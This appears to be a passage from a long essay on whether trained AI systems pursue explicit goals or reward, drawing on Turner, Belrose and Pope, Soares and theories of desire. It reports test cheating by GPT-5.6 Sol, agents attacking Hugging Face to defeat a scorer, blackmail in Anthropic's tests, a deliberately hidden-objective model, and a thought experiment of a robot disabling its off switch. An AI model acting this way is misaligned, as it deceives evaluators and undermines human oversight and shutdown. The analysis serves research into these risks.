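Training can also produce a model whose behaviour centres on its scorers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built one. They trained a language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, but left the rest out of this training.

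The model also exploited the held-back errors, which it had never practised exploiting. It did whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models. If it had learned only separate habits, such as adding chocolate, the training would not have affected how it handled these errors.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only send it prompts.

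The audited model wrote its replies without a reward model running. It had kept a description of reward models, as part of its general knowledge, and a disposition to act on that description. This is closer to the classical picture than anything in Xu and colleagues' results, because the same disposition produced new behaviour when combined with a new belief. But the researchers wrote the documents and chose the training to get this outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

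### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that ordinary training mostly won't produce a model that pursues reward as its goal. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a family that also includes GRPO. In these methods, reward determines how strongly the weights change after the model has acted, but reward is not an input when the model selects an action.

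Turner's example is an AI that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button whenever it succeeds. Its network processes trash, bins and its own movements while it works, so training strengthens the computations that deal with those things. The AI may later find out about the button, but pressing it has never earned the AI a reward, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. An AI that aims at a tidy room would also have a reason to leave the button alone, because retraining itself to press buttons would leave the room untidy.

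Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a maze's exit, and the exit is the only red object in the maze, then seeking reward, seeking the exit and seeking red things all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but most people don't organise their lives around copying their genes.

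Theorems guarantee that some learning methods will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent tries every action. A person whose brain worked that way would travel across the world to take a very pleasurable drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The argument depends on reward matching success at the intended task during training. That match fails when a test contains a mistake. A coding model that exploits the faulty test gets the reward, while one that makes an honest attempt may not, so training strengthens whatever led the first model to examine the test. Even if Turner's account of how reward works is correct, it predicts that models will learn to look for weaknesses in scorers if their training rewards this often enough.

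Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites gwern, a writer on AI, for the objection that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. AlphaZero is a plausible example, since with unlimited search it would choose every move by the game's final result. In practice its search is limited, so the network's forecasts decide most moves, and training has shaped those forecasts in the way Turner describes.

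Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, after language models had become known for gaming their tests. Turner distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. One is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated requirements in an unintended way, such as writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

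The best evidence for this comes from an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards opportunities to edit its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. His original essay assumed that a system would start reinforcement learning with no idea of reward and would develop other interests first. A language model has already read a great deal about reward before that stage, so the training could strengthen a tendency to think about it.

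### Evidence from models that cheat

In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
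|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

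GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently tell what would count as a pass and often aimed for that instead of the task in its instructions. This doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because METR was running an evaluation, and a high score would not normally have changed the model's weights. A system that pursued only training reward would therefore have had nothing to gain. The model behaved just as we would expect of a system that had learned to get work past a checker.

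One commenter on Turner's later post describes OpenAI's o3 model in similar terms, as drawn to solving "the task" but with an idea of the task that is closer to what the reward measured than to what people meant. The commenter doubts that o3 would tamper with its own reward if it could, yet expects this weaker tendency to carry many of the same risks. Another commenter asks whether the distinction matters once a model is in use, because there is usually no reward signal left to tamper with. It could matter again if models keep learning after release.

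Seeing a model cheat also isn't enough to tell why it cheated. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people often see a model game a task and conclude that faulty rewards in training taught it to. It criticises a paper that explains the problem with examples of faulty rewards, then shows language models cheating at chess without examining how the models were trained. A model might instead cheat because it learned from ordinary conversations to be eager to satisfy the user. METR adds that the wording of a task and of the agent's general instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

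Differences between developers suggest that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. A disposition that one sentence can suppress doesn't look much like a final goal, but the instruction still leaves a good deal of cheating unprevented.

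A low rate can also be misleading. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Mazeika has a similar concern about training with monitors. If a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the monitor is another scorer, and a model can learn to satisfy it without learning to be honest.

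The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking cybersecurity tests. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected the agents to be after the answer keys. They already had a way to get the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of the agents that joined the attack seemed to want information about the scorer so that they could get past this check.

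These agents treated the scorer as something to study and defeat, with its own rules and weak points. An agent that cared only about finding the answers would have been satisfied with them. A belief about the scorer led these agents to attack it, much as Marks and colleagues' model acted on what it had read about reward models, although nobody had set out to build agents like this.

Individual score-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. One hesitated, but the others apparently persuaded it to try an experiment that would make it fail. An agent that valued only its own score would have refused. This one may have adopted the group's success as its aim, or it may have copied the cooperation in the messages it read, as agents in the goal-drift experiments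 copied the actions in their histories.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from what they wrote, and Turner warns that a model's written reasoning is ambiguous on this point. A sentence about getting a higher reward might express an aim or be a loose way of talking about doing well. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

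## Whether these parts bring back the classical picture

None of the goal-like parts described so far passes all five tests. In the table, "disputed" marks results that people interpret in conflicting ways.

| Part | Separate | Replaceable | Controlling | Final | Meaning independent of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted goal | Yes: it is text in the prompt | Mostly: new text redirects most agents, but a long history can hold some to the old goal | Partly (disputed): agents usually follow it, but it is unclear why they sometimes don't | No (disputed): it lasts for one task, though some agents have defended it as if it were final | No: the model interprets the words |
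| Value network | No: one number combines goal and forecast | No: a new goal needs new training | Mostly: the search follows its scores, right or wrong | No: it forecasts a win that the rules define | No: its scores depend on what it has learned about play |
| Run-time goal or cost | Yes: it is a set of weights, a vector, an image or a cost function | Yes, within the range that training covered | Mostly: the planner searches for it, but its forecasts can be wrong | No: users can change it at any time (LeCun's permanent cost would pass, but nobody has built the full design) | Sometimes: a sensor reading has a fixed meaning, but an encoded image doesn't |
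| Reward model | Yes while it selects outputs; no once only its effects on another model remain | Yes while it selects outputs; otherwise a change takes more training | Partly (disputed): it shares control with the language model's habits, and it is unclear how far strong selection overrides them | No (disputed): training might make a high score the other model's aim | No: it learned what judges prefer |
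| Critic | Yes during training, but developers rarely release it | No: it would have to relearn its forecasts | Indirectly, through changes to the policy (disputed: similar signals may steer a released model) | No: it forecasts reward | No: its forecasts come from experience |

The parts that users can replace most easily are also the furthest from being final goals. In current language-model agents, for example, a user can rewrite a prompt in seconds, but the dispositions that persist across tasks came from training and are not stored in a separate component.

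### The case that explicit goals are back

On one reading, current systems bring back the part of the classical picture that matters most for safety. Agents act on stated goals and planners minimise stated cost functions, so arguments about how a goal-pursuing system would behave apply to them directly. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that AI systems have world models, which correspond to beliefs, and goal states, which correspond to desires.

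Suppose a delivery robot has the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible today. It can deliver ten, but there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off at midday, after five deliveries. Its expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If disabling the switch would reduce its deliveries by half a parcel, doing so raises the expected total to 9.5, so a planner that counts only parcels will disable the switch. An instruction that expires at midnight is enough to cause this, even if it isn't a final goal, provided it governs the robot's plans until then.

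But a stated goal would lead the robot to tamper with its off switch only if its world model included the switch, its plans extended past midday, and its cost function lacked a large enough penalty for tampering. V-JEPA 2 plans only a few arm movements, so the argument doesn't yet apply to it. Language models contain information about off switches and can plan a day ahead, but a prompted agent has no built-in procedure for finding the best plan for its goal. Even so, some of the agents that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests reasoned much like the robot. Further training greatly reduced the blackmail, although the prompts still gave the agents the same kind of goals.

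### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object to goal realism, their name for the view that goals are the underlying cause of what an AI does. They propose goal reductionism instead, the view that a trained network acquires many habits that particular situations activate. People may then describe the network as having a goal if this sums up its behaviour well.

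Their main target is an argument that training will probably produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to this argument, very many hidden goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour would help it gain power later, while far fewer goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. So if we have no reason to favour one goal over another, a hidden goal is supposed to be more likely.

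Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. Vastly more possible networks get those sums right and most others wrong than get nearly all sums right. By counting alone, the trained network would therefore be expected to fail on new sums, but networks do learn to add. Networks that fail in this way can exist, since other researchers have made them by rewarding mistakes on a separate set of examples, but ordinary training tends not to produce them.

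A goal realist might reply that if the contents of a goal slot explain everything else about a system, it may be fair to treat all possible contents as equally likely, even though it would be wrong to treat all possible behaviours that way. Reductionists reject this reply because they don't think systems have such a slot.

Systems that take a goal from a prompt or at run time clearly have a slot for it, but this doesn't support the counting argument, because a person chooses the goal rather than picking it at random from all possible goals. The argument about the delivery robot doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so it applies equally to a goal that the owner chose carefully. Explicit goals therefore support the worry about instrumental reasoning more than the worry that training will fill the slot with something arbitrary.

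Several commenters on the essay defended a version of the counting argument that gives more weight to outcomes a network could represent simply. This version is consistent with networks learning addition, but its supporters still expect most of the weight to fall on unintended goals. A sceptic mentioned an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was meant to collect had always been on that side. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

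Another commenter replied that an agent capable of scheming would do well in training whatever its goal was, so good performance would no longer be evidence that it had the intended goal. The game-playing agent could not scheme. Evidence from simple agents like it is therefore reassuring only if more capable agents settle on acceptable goals before they learn to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies might be aiming at flies or at small black dots, and natural selection can't favour one aim over the other where flies and dots always occur together. They answer that there is no precise fact about which the frog is aiming at. On their view, evolution and AI training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

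This standard is reasonable unless something searches for the unlikely situations, as KataGo's attackers did and as a planner with a learned score may do without an attacker.

Rajcic and Søgaard offer some experimental support for the reductionist view. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that the task produces no recognisable pattern in the weights.

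The experiment is weak evidence about agents because it used simple networks that sorted points into two groups, and the classifier was given only their weights, not their internal activity. The teams that found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' model could also examine its internal activity.

### What separation costs

Belrose and Pope also argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for goals because separation is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who has written about how AI systems could keep goals and abilities apart. A fully flexible system has to learn and store information that isn't useful for its current goal but might be useful for a later one. It also can't use shortcuts that work for only one goal.

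With successor features, this can require many more forecasts. An agent that only ever collects apples needs just one forecast for each action. If a user wants to be able to put any weights on 20 features, and the agent stores ten policies, it needs 200 forecasts for each action, and most of them may be irrelevant to what the user wants today. AlphaZero avoids these extra forecasts by training a network for one goal, but that network is of little use for any other.

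The extra overhead is justified when users want many different things. A company that sells a coding agent can't train a new network for every request, and a language model already has very broad knowledge from learning to predict text. We should therefore expect specialised networks where the goal stays the same, and something closer to a slot where it changes from day to day. Millidge's point concerns full separation, and a prompt provides partial separation with much less overhead.

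Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task is generally better than assembling separately trained modules. V-JEPA 2 may be an exception, because its developers trained its encoder and world model separately and it outperformed Octo. But the two systems learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

### Soares on messy minds

Nate Soares also expects the first advanced AI systems to lack a clean goal slot, but this doesn't reassure him. He thinks such a system will be a tangle of kludges, and that its eventual behaviour will depend on how it resolves the tensions between them. In his view, most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to aim reliably at anything at all, rather than choosing what it should aim at.

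One of Soares's examples is the problem of building an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. People sometimes respond with a training method that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. He thinks this misses the point, which is to build a mind whose abilities all serve one chosen goal and continue to do so as it reflects on itself.

He separately expects a mature superintelligence to have settled on a particular goal, at least in how it behaves. It may have something like a goal slot by then, but it wouldn't let anyone change the goal in it.

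Suppose an AI wants to produce water and then discovers that there are two kinds, ordinary water and heavy water. One part of it might favour ordinary water and another part heavy water, so that each keeps undoing the other's work. This is wasteful, so each part has a reason to disable the other or agree to a compromise, such as producing 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. After either outcome, the AI would seem to have a single stable goal, although nobody had chosen that goal.

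One objection is that people are the only general intelligence we know of, and they remain uncertain about what they want. An AI unsure which kind of water its goal referred to might also avoid irreversible steps until it learned more.

A prompt doesn't solve the problem Soares describes, because the tangle is in the weights. Today's agents show signs of this tangle, since trained values and old habits sometimes override the written goal. But most agents start each task with the same weights, so anything they resolve in one task is lost unless it is saved in a memory that the next task uses. This makes his prediction harder to assess until agents can keep the results of their own reflection.

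### Would training produce a wrapper?

Some writers use "wrapper-mind" for the structure that nostalgebraist questions, in which a fixed goal in an outer loop directs all of a system's skills. One defence of the idea starts with the variety of situations in training. Suppose training rewards a system according to some measure R. In a simple environment, habits can be enough to score well on R, just as a calculator can add without having a goal.

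If training covers many very different environments, any fixed set of habits will fail somewhere, because the habits serve something that usually but not always goes together with R. When they fail, the system scores badly and training corrects it. According to this argument, only explicit pursuit of R works everywhere. Any other goal would sometimes divert the system from R and reduce its reward, so training would gradually remove other goals too, leaving a system that pursues R at the expense of everything else.

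But a system with a different goal could earn the same rewards if it understood that it was being tested and pursued R only for as long as necessary, so training can't distinguish the two systems by their scores. The argument's defender replies that more varied training leaves fewer situations in which the deceptive system would behave differently. Critics answer that training can never cover every situation, and that a deceptive system could also avoid correction by exploring less or breaking out of training. If "varied enough" means only varied enough to produce a system that pursues R, the argument is circular.

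A more modest version is easier to defend. A system that often meets new situations has to invent new ways of acting, and training will favour systems whose inventions earn reward. This ability could come from a messy system as a whole rather than from a wrapper, and the system might aim at something that only resembles R.

Nostalgebraist doubts that even very general ability requires a wrapper. A person can see that winning at chess could bring prize money, which could pay for a car to fetch milk from the shop. People reason this way throughout their lives without doing it all for the sake of one permanent goal. Nostalgebraist cares about the question because a system with a wrapper would inevitably be hard to align, while one without might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion, as people are.

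Language models provide some evidence because their training is very varied. Some have learned to look for whatever will satisfy a scorer, as one would expect from the defence of wrapper-minds. But they also take on many different goals from their prompts, which doesn't look much like single-minded pursuit of reward.

### Knowing and caring in each part

In the classical picture, an AI could know what people value without caring about it, because its knowledge and its goal would be in different places. Only some parts of current systems separate knowing from caring in this way.

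A prompted agent has to understand its goal text to act on it, but understanding isn't enough. A model summarising a charity's mission understands it as well as a model told to carry it out. The two act differently because their instructions differ, but both the understanding and the readiness to act on the instruction are in the weights.

A value network doesn't separate knowledge from goals, because the information about king safety in AlphaZero's network exists only as part of its estimate of who will win.

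A planner with a world model and a separate cost function comes closest to the classical division between knowledge and goals. Its world model might predict that a movement will knock over a cup, but if the cost function doesn't include spills, the prediction has no effect on the planner's choice. An engineer can add a penalty for spills, and the same prediction will then count against the movement. A penalty for human distress is harder to add because no sensor measures distress, so the cost function as well as the world model would have to contain some of the relevant knowledge.

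A reward model predicts approval, and it doesn't pursue anything until another process optimises its score. It could grade essays for years without causing anyone to write a better one. Making the model more accurate helps it predict what people approve of, but that knowledge is also useful for deceiving them.

A critic has even less influence, since it affects behaviour only through training. The value neurons in released models are harder to classify. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which the brain tracked the animal's progress through a task without needing to represent a specific goal. Value neurons might likewise track the model's progress through whatever task it is doing, and this would be knowledge about a goal rather than a preference for it.

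### Which parts count as desires

Caring about something normally includes wanting it, so it helps to ask which of these parts would count as desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several philosophical theories of desire to language agents like the residents of Smallville.

**Dispositional theories** define desire by what someone tends to do. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. One resident of Smallville, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this behaviour good evidence of a desire on such a theory.

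The desire belongs to the agent as a whole, because the goal text can't act by itself. A planner with a world model and a cost function could also have desires in this sense, and so could AlphaZero, which chooses moves that would lead to a win if its forecasts were right. A reward model or a critic only produces estimates, so it would have no desires of its own.

A related view is **interpretationism**, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses in connection with language models. On this view, a system has a desire if attributing the desire to it explains its behaviour well, and no particular internal state is necessary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that the attribution must explain more than a description of the system as a physical object or an artefact would. Otherwise, a thermometer might count as having beliefs.

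An interpretationist would attribute desires to roughly the same whole systems as a dispositionalist would, but might not infer a system's desire from the label on one of its parts. For instance, a wish to avoid lawsuits might poorly explain what the hospital planner does. This is close to goal reductionism. However, some interpretationists insist the desires they attribute are real, and compare them to tectonic plates, which we believe in because they belong to the best theory of geology. On their view, each conversation with a language model may also be a separate agent with its own desires, which fits how prompted goals work.

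**Representational theories** require beliefs and desires to be representations inside the system. Jerry Fodor's conditions are that a belief or desire has content, that it has causal effects, and that common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires are mostly true of it. A written goal does well on all three, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that English is the "language of thought" of agents with such goals.

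A goal image in V-JEPA 2's planner could also qualify, since it represents a scene and causes the arm to move. A value of 0.6 is more like a belief, because it represents how likely a win is. The theory has more trouble with trained dispositions. A model may resist helping with surveillance even though nothing in its prompt expresses this aversion, so a search for written goals would miss it.

Researchers could look for the missing desire inside the network, but they would need to know what to look for. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether tools for examining a model's internals can identify a desire without evidence from the model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

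Some theories require more than either. On the hedonic theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. No part in the table would then be a desire unless the system could have feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could act from duty without feeling any pleasure.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. A standard example of mere disposition is a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but no interest in listening. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals. An agent that plans how to follow its prompt could then qualify. The GPT-OSS-20B agent that sometimes picked up useless keys would be more like the man with the radios.

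**Reward-based theories** define desire by its role in learning. Roughly, Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, so that getting it drives learning. A win would qualify in AlphaZero's training. For a language model, the closest equivalent is whatever a reward model or checking program scores highly during training. A critic would supply an expectation to compare with the reward, so it would contribute to learning without being a desire. A prompted goal usually doesn't drive learning, because the weights don't change while the agent works.

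Oddly, this means a model could seem to lose its desires on the day its developer stops training it, although it behaves exactly as it did the day before. A person who temporarily can't learn presumably still wants things, but that person still has a reward system, while a released model usually has no scorer attached.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws a related distinction between supervised learning, in which a system learns to match examples of the right output, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the consequences of its outputs. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only this kind of training is sensitive to an output's value as a means to something else. On this view, reward models wouldn't be agents, because they learn from recorded judgements, but a language model that learns from their scores could be.

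The distinction is hard to apply to direct preference optimisation, which learns from recorded judgements but in theory has the same optimal model as reinforcement learning. If the two methods produced identical networks, it would be strange to call only one of the networks an agent. V-JEPA 2 is hard to classify for a different reason. Its world model learned by predicting video, but its planner chooses each movement for its expected result, which is a good reason to call the system an agent.

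### Where the positions predict different behaviour

Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. If they are right, experiments should be able to settle much of this dispute.

One test is to replace a goal partway through a task. If the explicit goal governs the system, the agent should change its sub-goals as well as its next action, and stop protecting the results of the old goal. If goals only summarise habits, the old behaviour should continue wherever the agent's history or training supports it. In the trading simulations, some models switched to the new goal and others didn't.

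The positions also differ on what happens as a system searches harder for a high score. Belrose and Pope expect absurd plans, such as constant cleaning in a hospital. The argument about the delivery robot implies that some plans would gain resources or prevent interference. The experiments on over-optimisation can't settle this, because they mostly involved short written replies, which left little room for either kind of plan. A better test would use long plans and vary the strength of the search separately from how much the scorer has learned about the world.

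More varied training should also help distinguish the views. The defender of wrapper-minds expects it to make a system pursue the training reward more consistently and so be harder to redirect with a prompt. If Millidge is right about the tradeoffs of flexibility, varying the goals themselves should make flexibility more worthwhile, and agents should follow new prompts better. Researchers could train similar models on narrow and broad sets of tasks, then test how readily they take on a new goal and how often they exploit a faulty scorer.

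Soares and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about agents that can reflect for a long time and keep the results. Soares expects such an agent to gradually resolve the conflicts between its goals and then resist attempts to change the outcome. If nostalgebraist's comparison with people is right, the agent's goals could keep shifting, and a good argument could still change its mind. To test this, researchers would need agents with lasting memories and conflicting goals, and would have to check whether the agents stayed open to correction as they became more consistent.
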